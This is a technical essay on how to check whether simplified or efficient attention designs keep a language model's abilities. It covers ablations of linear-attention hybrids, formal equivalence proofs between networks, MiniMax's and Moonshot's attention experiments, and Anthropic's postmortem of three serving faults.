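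Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, 2025) tested how much each kind of attention contributes to such a hybrid. They converted Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B with the LoLCATs method, using a window of 64 tokens and linear attention for everything before it. They also tested a version of Llama3.1-8B that the LoLCATs developers had published. In each model they set the output of one or both kinds of attention to zero and ran six multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, school science and academic knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

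| Active attention | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B (published version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (original) | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| None | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Switching off linear attention in the hybrid version of Mistral-7B made almost no difference to its average score. Using linear attention alone scored about the same as using no attention, and both were close to the 33.3% that random guessing would average on these benchmarks. The hybrid therefore kept most of the original model's score with almost no contribution from linear attention.

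The averages also overstate how well the conversion preserved performance. The Mistral hybrid keeps 95.9% of the original's score but only about 92% of the original's margin over random guessing. Conversion lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.5% to 45.4% for Mistral-7B and from 63.9% to 48.8% for Llama3-8B.

### Why short questions hid the problem

Linear attention in these models receives only the tokens outside the 64-token window. If a question and its answer fit within that window (roughly 50 words), linear attention receives no tokens, and switching it off can't change the score.

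One of the benchmarks, WinoGrande, asks which of two people or things a short text refers to. Benfeghoul and colleagues also built hybrids with the original weights unchanged. With or without linear attention, these hybrids scored exactly the same on WinoGrande as the original models (69.93% for Mistral-7B and 71.67% for Llama3-8B), as one would expect if every question fits into the window. The paper doesn't give question lengths, but most questions in the common-sense and school science benchmarks are short too.

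Even a longer question may not need linear attention. Both models have 32 layers, so their 64-token windows can carry information up to 32 × 63 = 2,016 tokens forward. Only linear attention could supply a fact from 3,000 tokens earlier, but none of the six benchmarks has questions anywhere near that long.

HellaSwag was an exception in one model. The Llama3-8B hybrid scored 71.62% on it, but 65.08% without linear attention. The benchmark has about 10,000 questions, so a drop of 6.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Mistral-7B the drop was only 0.7 points.

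The underuse of linear attention seems to come from the first stage of training. After that stage, linear attention alone scored 47.2% in a version of Mistral-7B where it had been trained by itself to match full attention, and 35.4% in a version where it had been trained together with the window. Presumably the window already supplied most of the right output in the second version, so linear attention had little to learn.

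### Making the model use both parts

Benfeghoul and colleagues propose three remedies:

- *Adding the window afterwards*: they train linear attention alone to imitate full attention, and add the window only when the model runs.
- *HedgeCATs*: they train linear attention in the same way, then briefly fine-tune it together with the window.
- *Scheduled dropout*: during fine-tuning they switch off the window at random, 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, 75% in the second and 50% after that.

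| Conversion | Mistral-7B, both parts | Mistral-7B, window only | Llama3-8B, both parts | Llama3-8B, window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs method | 65.48 | 65.56 | 67.55 | 66.08 |
| Window added afterwards | 66.02 | 61.66 | 67.91 | 61.83 |
| HedgeCATs, one pass | 65.85 | 65.09 | 68.99 | 66.02 |
| Scheduled dropout, five passes | 66.30 | 64.04 | 68.58 | 64.65 |

With each remedy, the models scored slightly higher than with the LoLCATs method, and their scores fell further when linear attention was turned off. The effect was largest on HellaSwag. When the team added the window to Llama3-8B afterwards, the hybrid scored 71.7%, compared with 44.5% for the window alone.

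Benfeghoul and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that all their own methods consistently outperform the LoLCATs hybrids. The published Llama3.1-8B hybrid scored 71.08%, while adding the window afterwards gave 68.71% in the same model. Another version of dropout, which widened the window from 4 tokens to 64 during training, scored 61.42% with Mistral-7B.

The remedies also didn't restore the MMLU performance lost in the conversion, and the Llama3-8B hybrids in the table still scored only 49% to 51%. Because the team used the same six benchmarks throughout, the results don't show whether the repaired models can use facts from thousands of tokens back, which is the main reason to add linear attention.

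### Limits of ablation

Ablation is a good way to check a test suite. If a score stays the same when a component is completely off, that score could hardly have shown that the component was faulty. The component may still be useful on other inputs, because an ablation depends on its test inputs just as much as a benchmark comparison does. Even a perfect version of linear attention, for example, would have made no difference to the WinoGrande score.

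It also matters whether researchers remove a component or run it alone. In Llama3-8B, after the first stage of HedgeCATs training, linear attention alone scored 34.6%, about the same as no attention, but adding it to window attention raised the average from 61.8% to 67.9%. Researchers who tested linear attention only by itself would have missed its benefit, which appeared only in combination.

A large drop can be misleading too, because switching off a component may disrupt the rest of the network. Many transformers attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and can fail when a limited attention window excludes it. Some of the 27-point gain on HellaSwag may therefore come from giving the model a substitute for the missing early tokens. Researchers could test how much of the gain depends on the content of those tokens by changing the early part of the passage and checking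 whether the answers change.

Other parts of a network may also take over the work of a disabled component. Gupta and colleagues measured this in models that complete a sentence with the right name. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, found it in a model about the size of GPT-2 Small that had to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. Somani identified a set of components for this task that included two attention heads. With both heads off, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. With the whole set off, it chose correctly on only 710, when guessing would give about 640. Disabling only the two heads would have made them seem unimportant, because the model could still produce almost all of the same answers without them.

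### Proving a bound over a region

A formal equivalence check tries to prove that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in a region X,

where f is the original network, g is the simplified one and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. The proof covers every input in the region, including those that nobody will ever test.

A network with a single neuron is enough to show how this works. Let

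f = ReLU(2x + 0.1y) and g = ReLU(2x),

where ReLU is a common activation function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The simplified network has lost its connection to y. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1|y|. If y stays between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1, whatever the value of x. At x = 1 and y = 100, f gives 12 and g gives 2, so the difference is 10.

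For larger networks, a program calculates bounds one layer at a time. The simplest approach is to find the range of each network's values separately and subtract one range from the other. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) show in *ReluDiff* that this can greatly overestimate the difference. Suppose the original network computes 2.1x, the simplified network computes 2x, and x lies between −1 and 1. Their ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, so subtracting gives −4.1 to 4.1. The true difference is always between −0.1 and 0.1, but the calculation misses this because it ignores that both networks receive the same x.

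ReluDiff, the program described in the paper, instead tracks the difference between matching neurons. If a connection has weight w in the original and w′ in the simplified network, then

new difference = w′ × old difference + (w′ − w) × original neuron's value.

Suppose the two neurons above each pass through ReLU and then a connection whose weight is 3.1 in the original model and 3 in the simplified one. The neurons differ by at most 0.1 and the original neuron's value is at most 2.1, so the outputs differ by at most 3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.51. They differ by exactly this much at x = 1, where the outputs are 6.51 and 6.

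The bounds become looser with many neurons. Suppose two neurons each have a difference of 0.1y, with y between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true differences cancel, but a program that records only the range −0.1 to 0.1 for each must allow for a difference of up to 0.2. A neuron that is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others is also hard to bound tightly, because no single linear formula describes it. To tighten the bounds, ReluDiff splits the region into smaller ones and repeats the calculation, which can take a very long time.

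Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use zonotopes to reduce the problem. Zonotopes represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. In the last example, both differences are 0.1 times the same variable, so the program can cancel them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the example of a network and an exact copy. Tracking the difference between them proves that it is zero, while using a separate zonotope for each network does not rule out a difference.

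### Network sizes and run times

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had shortened from 32 bits to 16. Of these, 45 are for advising pilots on avoiding other aircraft, three for recognizing handwritten digits, and one for identifying what a person is doing from a smartphone's movements. They limited each attempt to 30 minutes. The table gives most of the results.

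| Task | Hidden neurons | Region of inputs | Proofs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 300 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 123 of 142 | 13 hours |
| Digits | 300 | Every pixel within 3 grey levels of a test image | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds |
| Digits | 1,024 | Same | 100 of 100 | 78 seconds |
| Digits | 4,096 | Same | 22 of 100 | 39 hours |
| Digits | 4,096 | Three pixels take any value, the rest stay fixed | 100 of 100 | 5 minutes |
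| Activity | 500 | Every input within 0.1 of a test example | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds |

Grey levels run from 0 to 255, so even the regions in which every pixel could vary were small. In all, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and the better of two older programs proved 413. When a program fails to prove a property, the networks may still differ by no more than ε, because the program may have run out of time or computed bounds that were too loose.

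Proving that two networks' outputs are close also doesn't guarantee that they give the same answer. If the original's two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.9, a change of 0.1 in each can reverse their order. Teuber and colleagues therefore also consider *top-1 equivalence*, which requires both networks to choose the same answer for every input in the region. They prove that checking this is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every pair of networks, although many pairs may be easy to check.

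A harder problem is that over a large region there is typically no equivalence to prove, because, as Teuber and colleagues note, pruning always changes some answers. They suggest requiring agreement only where the original model gives its answer a probability of at least δ. If δ is 90%, the original's highest logit must lead every other logit by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The answer therefore stays the same if simplification changes every logit by less than half that lead, or about 1.1.

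Their program, VeryDiff, proved such claims for 77 combinations of networks and settings in a particle physics task, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On claims that both programs could prove, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. But some of these proofs are of little use, because for three networks, neither program could prove agreement unless the original network was at least 99.99999% confident.

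*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way, so that the difference must be small only on a stated share of the region. A strict check would reject both a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of a region and one that deviates on 10%, but this method distinguishes them. Li, Song and Li tested it on aircraft and image networks.

The guaranteed share can be far too low. In one of their examples, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, with x spread evenly from −1 to 1. Their formula guarantees that the difference stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for 23.6% of the range, up from 13.9% with an older formula. But the upper limit never exceeds 0.43, and the lower limit is above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.56, so these limits actually guarantee about 78%. The share is also a fraction of the region's volume, which may have little to do with how often each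 part of the region occurs in use.

Other recent work builds on these methods. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network to verify its compressed version. This approach works better for quantized networks than for pruned ones. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) adapts VeryDiff to networks in which polynomials replace the activation functions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the difference between a transformer's feed-forward block and a transcoder, a network that imitates the block in a form that is easier to interpret, over a box of possible inputs.

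These methods are still far from handling whole language models. GPT-2 XL has 48 feed-forward networks with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total, while ReluDiff struggled with 4,096. Attention makes the task even harder because it multiplies queries by keys, and both vary with the input.

### A proof about part of a language model

Somani got around these obstacles by changing the model. He started with a model the size of GPT-2 Small that used an activation function made of straight lines and replaced softmax with sparsemax, which gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. Somani then removed LayerNorm, which raised the loss by 0.0087, and replaced attention heads with short programs that select tokens by their identity and position. Only the programs' connections to the rest of the network were trained further.

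The proof concerns a small path through this model, which runs from the token vectors through the first feed-forward network and one program to the output. It covers the choice between a single and a double quotation mark on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. Using exact arithmetic, Somani's software took 67 seconds to prove four properties:

1. The path always chooses the correct mark.
2. Its choice doesn't change with irrelevant parts of the prompt.
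3. Each of its three links is necessary, since removing any one of them changes the choice on 640 prompts.
4. The choice stays the same if every entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

Somani acknowledges that running all the prompts would be enough to check the choices. The fourth property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many vectors. The calculation divides the correct mark's lead by the largest effect that changing every entry by one unit could have on that lead. For example, if the lead were 3 and the effect were 200, the choice would withstand changes of up to 0.015 in each entry. The smallest value for any of the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

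Other results are measurements. The full model also chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts, and its perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) rose from 24.67 to 25.57 after the attention heads were replaced. The links are necessary only within the path, since the full model still has its other route to most of the answers. The proof compares the path with a rule that states the correct answer, not with the original model, so it provides no evidence about whether the changes harmed the model's other abilities.

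Somani's earlier attempts show how easily tests can suggest an exact match. Somani first tried to find a small set of existing components that always chose the right closing mark. For brackets, one set was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. Another set, selected on 512 prompts, was right on 255 of 256 new ones. A third, selected on 768 prompts, was right on all 512 new ones, but only because it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

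### Whether use stays inside the region

A proof for |y| ≤ 1 does not cover y = 100, so its value depends on whether users' inputs stay within the proven region. For a network with a few measured inputs, software can check every input against that region. An aircraft system could compare its five measurements with the ranges in the proof and switch to the original network whenever one is out of range.

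This would be less useful for the digit networks. Their regions allow each pixel to differ by at most three grey levels from one of 100 test images. A newly written digit will almost certainly differ by more somewhere, so the proofs would not cover it. Teuber and colleagues' confidence condition allows much larger regions, but a developer would have to run the original network to check whether a new input meets it, which removes the reason for having a simplified one.

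With text, a region is difficult even to define. Somani's region is a list of prompts, so software could easily check whether a prompt is on it, but few prompts in ordinary use would be. The solver also found that the verified property fails on a short artificial input outside the list. Even for prompts on the list, the proof applies to exact arithmetic, while the model runs on hardware that rounds. Somani compared the two and found that the relevant logits differed by at most about 10⁻⁸, but the comparison covered only a finite set of inputs.

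## Attention changes at full scale and faults found in service

No existing proof method can handle a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A company that wants to change the attention in a model of that size has to train versions with and without the change and compare them. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has done this several times. It moved from a hybrid of linear and full attention to full attention alone, and then to a design in which each token attends to only selected parts of the text.

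### MiniMax's first hybrid

MiniMax-Text-01 combined layers of full attention with layers of Lightning Attention, a kind of linear attention. *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025) reports that, during development, such hybrids scored as well as full attention on MMLU, MATH, BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems) and LongBench (questions about long texts), the benchmarks most developers used at the time. At a larger scale, the hybrids were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning.

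The team then built proxy metrics, tests that take less compute and were meant to reveal this weakness early, and revised the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But MiniMax did not know whether the proxies would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses, because it had not run those experiments. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report on its next generation of models, calls the link between proxy metrics and real performance "fragile".

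Neither account gives scores for the multi-hop deficits, so outsiders can't judge their size. It is also unclear why the early tests missed them. The small hybrids may already have been worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which case a better test would have caught the deficits. Or the deficits may have appeared only in the larger model, in which case no test of a small one could have found them. Running the multi-hop tests on the small hybrids would help distinguish these explanations.

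Revising a model until it passes a test also weakens the evidence from passing, because a revision may raise the test score without fixing the underlying weakness. The same problem arises when developers try 20 compression settings and keep whichever one passes.

MiniMax also ran into serious problems with numerical precision when it trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. The problems led the company to re-examine the arithmetic of Lightning Attention, and it reports that linear attention is far more sensitive to precision than full attention. A developer could therefore test linear attention at high precision and full attention at low precision, find no loss in either test, and still get a poor model by using linear attention at low precision.

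### Sliding windows in M2

MiniMax's next model, M2, has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion per token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its feed-forward networks. All 62 layers use full attention.

Before settling on this design, the team tried limiting part of the attention to sliding windows. They converted a model that had started training with full attention, then trained it for hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens. They varied the proportion of window attention and the position encoding, and mixed the two kinds of attention within layers and between them. Every version got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. The table shows scores before fine-tuning.

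| Test | Full attention | With windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word extraction, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word extraction, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER lookups, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER lookups, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation from Kalamang | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

In word extraction, the model has to list the most common words in a long text. In the lookup test, it has to find the values that belong to several keys. In the translation tests, it has to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with so few speakers that the model has to learn it from material in the prompt.

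A developer who tested only MMLU, MATH and RULER at 32,000 tokens (where both models scored near the maximum) would have found no loss. At 128,000 tokens, the windows lowered scores by 18 points on word extraction but only 6 on lookups. Word extraction requires counting words across the whole text, while each lookup requires information from only one place, which the remaining full attention may still reach.

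The results after fine-tuning are less clear. MiniMax tested both versions on seven agent benchmarks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Full attention scored higher on five of them, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair (54.7 against 50.2), and the telecom part of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service (32.5 against 21.0). The windowed version scored higher on the retail part of τ²-Bench (67.5 against 62.3) and on XBench-ds, which tests web research (63.0 against 58.0). If the two designs were equally good, full attention would score higher on at least five of seven benchmarks about 23% of the time.

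MiniMax calls the window versions significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens, but it gives no confidence intervals, and some of the test sets are very small. GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, had 103 tasks, so the gap between full attention's 53.4 and the window version's 51.5 is two tasks. If 20% of the answers changed between right and wrong from one version to the other, the standard error of the difference in scores would be √(0.2/103), or 4.4 points. A five-point gap in either direction on a benchmark of that size is therefore weak evidence. The 11.5-point loss on the telecom tasks and the large losses on long texts before fine-tuning are harder to attribute to chance.

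On shorter tasks, the windowed version did about as well as the one with full attention. It scored higher on IFBench, a test of following instructions (27.2 against 23.1), and lower on GPQA-Diamond (72.7 against 75.3). Both versions scored 86.7 on AIME 2025, which is equivalent to solving 26 of the 30 problems.

### Converting a model or training it from scratch

MiniMax attributes the losses to restricting retrieval heads, which fetch facts from earlier in the text, and induction heads, which continue patterns that have appeared before. It found that many of these heads form early in training and that later training can hardly change them. Limiting them to a window therefore removes an ability that the model cannot easily rebuild. Developers could leave full attention in the heads that need it, but MiniMax considers it nearly impossible to find them all by hand. Any search for them also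 depends on the texts used, just as the ablations of converted hybrids depended on short questions.

If this explanation is right, a model trained with windows from the beginning might do much better, because its retrieval heads would form in the layers that keep full attention. The M2 experiments don't test this. They are good evidence against converting a model like M2 to sliding windows late in its training, and weaker evidence against windows in general. MiniMax recommends looking at the long-text performance of GPT-OSS, CWM and Gemma, which are model families from other developers.

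Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, argues that MiniMax found efficient attention not yet ready for a product of that size. He rejects the common reading that the company had shown it to be a dead end. Part of the problem is software. Many requests begin with the same text, so a server can store and reuse the results for that text, which Scholak argues removes much of the advantage of efficient attention. He has an interest in the question, since his own team is working on hybrids, but MiniMax's article supports him. The company expects linear and sparse attention to become more useful as texts get longer, and it considers the main software problems solvable.

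MiniMax reports that performance dropped when it converted a full-attention model to sliding windows. Scholak mistakenly writes that the conversion was to Lightning Attention. Lightning Attention had its own problems in the earlier hybrid, but the M2 scores are not evidence about it.

Scholak also suggests that software could choose which layers keep full attention. NVIDIA used this kind of search for Jet-Nemotron, a family of models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. One version has 36 layers, of which 3 were to use full attention, 7 windowed attention and 26 linear attention, and there are about 30.5 billion ways to arrange them. M2 is 57 times as large as the 4-billion-parameter model, and Scholak acknowledges that nobody has published results at that scale.

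### Kimi Linear

In the same week as MiniMax's article, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published much more favourable results for a hybrid in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The model has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. In the linear layers, each part of the running summary fades at its own rate, so the model can forget some information quickly and keep the rest. Each attention head in these layers stores 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, and some keys have to overlap once a text exceeds 128 tokens, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The full-attention layers can still retrieve each value separately.

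Zhang and colleagues compared the hybrid with a model with full attention throughout, and with GDN-H, a hybrid with an older kind of linear attention. All three had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. They trained each from scratch on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, so this experiment avoids the problem of converting an existing model. The long-text tests used texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

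| Test | Full attention | GDN-H | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| RepoQA (finding code) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (multi-hop questions) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

*Kimi Linear* claims in its abstract a sizeable lead over full attention "across all evaluated tasks", but its tables contradict this. Full attention did better on LongBench v2, Frames and one of two tests from Long Code Arena. After fine-tuning, it also did slightly better on LiveBench and EvalPlus. Kimi Linear's loss on Frames is relevant because multi-hop reasoning was the weakness of MiniMax's first hybrid, but a gap of 1.7 points without a confidence interval is limited evidence.

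Zhang and colleagues rank GDN-H above full attention on short texts but below it on long ones. If Moonshot had run only the short tests, it could have adopted GDN-H as an improvement and missed the losses on long texts.

A change in how the model encodes position had a similar effect. The main version of Kimi Linear has no separate position encoding in its full-attention layers. When the team added the usual kind, scores on short texts stayed about the same, but the average on long texts fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below the average for full attention. The advantage on long texts therefore depends on the whole design, not just the linear layers.

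The choice of text affected even average loss. In a smaller model, the team also tried seven linear layers for every full-attention layer instead of three. Perplexity on the training text was 9.23 with both ratios, but on a separate collection of high-quality text that differed a lot from the training text, it was 5.70 with seven linear layers and 5.65 with three.

These comparisons are stronger than benchmark scores for one converted model, because the models share their size and training data. But they cover only 1.4 trillion tokens of training and texts of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot trained the released version on 5.7 trillion tokens, and it accepts texts of up to a million. The speedup of up to six times applies to texts of a million tokens, and the comparison did not test accuracy at that length.

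Moonshot later used a modified version of this attention in its larger model Kimi K3, which shows that the company had confidence in the design. But finding out whether full attention would have made K3 better would require a second K3 with full attention.

### Choosing which text to read

A sliding window drops tokens based on their position, whereas sparse attention can select them by content. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier text for relevance, and ordinary attention then processes only the highest-scoring parts. In DeepSeek's version, the indexer scores each token separately, and all attention heads use the same selection.

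MiniMax adopted a related method for M3, the successor to its M2 series. It had announced the plan by the time it published its M2 report, as VentureBeat reported in *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. M3 has about 428 billion parameters and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

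*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, an indexer gives every earlier block the score of its most relevant token and picks 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the new token. The attention heads form four groups, each with its own selection of blocks. A head therefore reads at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 tokens, however long the text is.

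A test of the method compared three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One version used full attention, another used sparse attention for almost all of its training, and the third switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
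| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| VisualWebBench (reading web pages) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that sparse attention performs on par with full attention. That looks right on average, but the scores vary too much to show that the two perform within a narrow margin of each other. The version with sparse attention from the start gained 12.8 points on VisualWebBench, and it is hard to see why reading less of the text would help that much. Some of the difference may come from chance variation between training runs. Hooker and colleagues averaged out such variation by training 30 copies of each image classifier, but doing so at this size would take an enormous amount of computation. With one run per design, a real loss of two or three points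 on one benchmark could easily go unnoticed.

As with the converted hybrids, short questions don't test the change to attention. A text of up to 2,048 tokens has at most 16 blocks, so the indexer selects all of them and the layer attends to everything that full attention would. Scores on such questions show only whether training with sparse attention harmed the model's other abilities.

The tests at 128,000 tokens do examine the selection. After about 140 billion more tokens of training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.12 on RULER, against 72.00 for full attention. On HELMET, another collection of long-text tasks, it scored 45.93 against 46.53. Within RULER, it gained 2.24 points on lookups and lost 1.35 on extracting common words. That loss is far smaller than the 18 points M2 lost on word extraction with windows, but the models and scores are not directly comparable, since even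 full attention scored only 46.35 on this part of the test.

Word extraction should be harder for a model that can read only a limited selection of blocks. A text of 128,000 tokens has 1,024 blocks. In one layer, each of the four groups can choose 15 blocks besides the current one, so for one token they read at most 4 × 15 + 1 = 61 blocks together. This is not a hard limit on what the model can use, because other layers and other tokens can read different blocks and pass on what they find. But it is a reason to test on both sides of 61, by scattering the facts needed for an answer over 10, 60, 100 and 500 blocks and seeing where the sparse model starts to fall behind.

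The evidence on agent tasks is weaker because Lai and colleagues measured only perplexity, which was almost the same for all three versions. On SWE-bench, it was 1.216 for full attention, 1.218 for the model with sparse attention from the start and 1.216 for the converted one. Perplexity averages over every token, so a rare but serious error can barely change it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a distant fact, and that the indexer misses the fact, so the token's probability falls from 90% to 1%. The agent might then edit the wrong file, but the average loss would rise by only 0.00045 nats, and perplexity would go from 1.216 to about 1.2165.

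In a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, the team also compared the indexer with a sliding window that read the same number of tokens. The window gave higher perplexity on the agent tasks throughout training. This agrees with the M2 results and suggests that choosing text by content works better than choosing it by position.

Lai and colleagues also measured how many of the blocks with the most attention the indexer selected. This is useful because it tests the changed part directly, but good agreement doesn't always mean the model is working well. In early experiments, the training signal for the indexer also affected the rest of the model, and scores on short benchmarks gradually fell. The team attributes this to the model simplifying its own attention, which made it easier for the indexer to predict. They fixed the problem by letting that signal train only the indexer.

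MiniMax describes M3's sparse attention as preserving model quality. The direct comparison used a model with 109 billion parameters, about a quarter of M3's size, and texts an eighth as long as the million tokens M3 is meant to handle. MiniMax's first hybrid had also matched full attention in smaller models, so the company's history is a reason for caution. But the tested model is already large, and sparse attention can in principle reach any earlier token, which a window can't. Lai and colleagues themselves list a remaining gap in long-text retrieval as a problem to solve.

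All of these comparisons come from the companies that developed the models. Outsiders can test M3 or Kimi Linear on tasks they choose, but they would also need a matching model with full attention to measure the effect of the attention change.

### Three faults in Anthropic's software

A model's answers can get worse after release even if its weights and architecture stay the same, because the software that runs it changes. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explains three faults that affected its Claude models that August and September.

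| Fault | Models affected | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Very unlikely tokens got high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| The most likely token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September (12 September for Opus 3) |

The last of these faults came from an approximate computation. When Claude writes, the software keeps the most likely next tokens, typically enough for their probabilities to add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random. Finding the most likely tokens takes time because the model runs across many chips, so Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

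Such mistakes would hardly matter, but a bug in the compiler (the program that translates the code for Google's TPU chips) made the method return completely wrong results for some configurations and some numbers of simultaneous requests. Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 95%, 3% and 1%. If the 95% token disappears, the software chooses between the other two and picks the 3% token 75% of the time.

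An earlier workaround had hidden the problem. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped the most likely token, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, and they could rank different tokens highest. The company added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, after finding that it was no longer much slower.

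The fault could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so testers could not assume, as they usually would, that the system was deterministic.

This part of the system would have been easier to test than a language ability. The correct result is a sorted list of probabilities, so a program can compare the approximate method with an exact one for any request. But the comparison would catch this fault only if it ran on the same chips and with the same numbers of simultaneous requests as in actual use.

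The episode involved the software around a model whose weights had not changed, so unlike the attention experiments, it provides no evidence about whether a simplified architecture loses abilities. The approximation still resembles an architectural simplification in one respect: its developers expected errors only where they would do no harm, but they were wrong under conditions that their tests did not cover.

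### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tries them on a small group of users first. It gives several reasons why these methods missed the three faults. The scores were noisy, and Claude often recovers from a single mistake, such as a wrong token. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

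The routing fault was also hard to detect because it initially sent only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. If those servers lowered accuracy by 20 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average loss would be 0.16 points. At a flip rate of 10%, a paired test would need about 240,000 items to detect that loss with 80% power. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests, so the average loss would be 3.2 points and about 600 items would be enough.

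Both calculations assume that test requests go through the same routing as users' requests. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server would never reveal this fault, however many items it had. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

The routing was also "sticky": once a request had reached a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had far worse results than average. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

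Sticky routing complicates any outside test of a hosted model. A customer of a company that hosts open models may want to know whether the host has quantized the model or introduced a fault. Because the weights are public, the customer can run the same questions on a reference copy and compare the answers item by item. Some answers will flip just because the hardware or software differs, as Kübler and colleagues found, so the customer also needs a second faithful copy to measure how many flips are normal. But if sticky routing sends all 10,000 questions to the same few servers, the customer learns little about the others. The customer would need to spread the test over different accounts, regions and times of day.

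### Complaints as evidence

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August, but the company could not distinguish them from normal variation until late in the month, when they had become frequent enough to prompt an investigation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests had sent more of them to the wrong servers, but the company did not immediately connect the two events.

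Users' reports also helped show which models were affected. Anthropic first found the missing-token fault in Haiku 3.5, then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched it. The company added Opus 3 to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, eight days after removing the faulty code from Haiku 3.5. It could never reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but removed the code there as a precaution.

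Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that an earlier fault had affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Published accounts can't show how common such faults are, because they include only those that somebody noticed and a company chose to explain.

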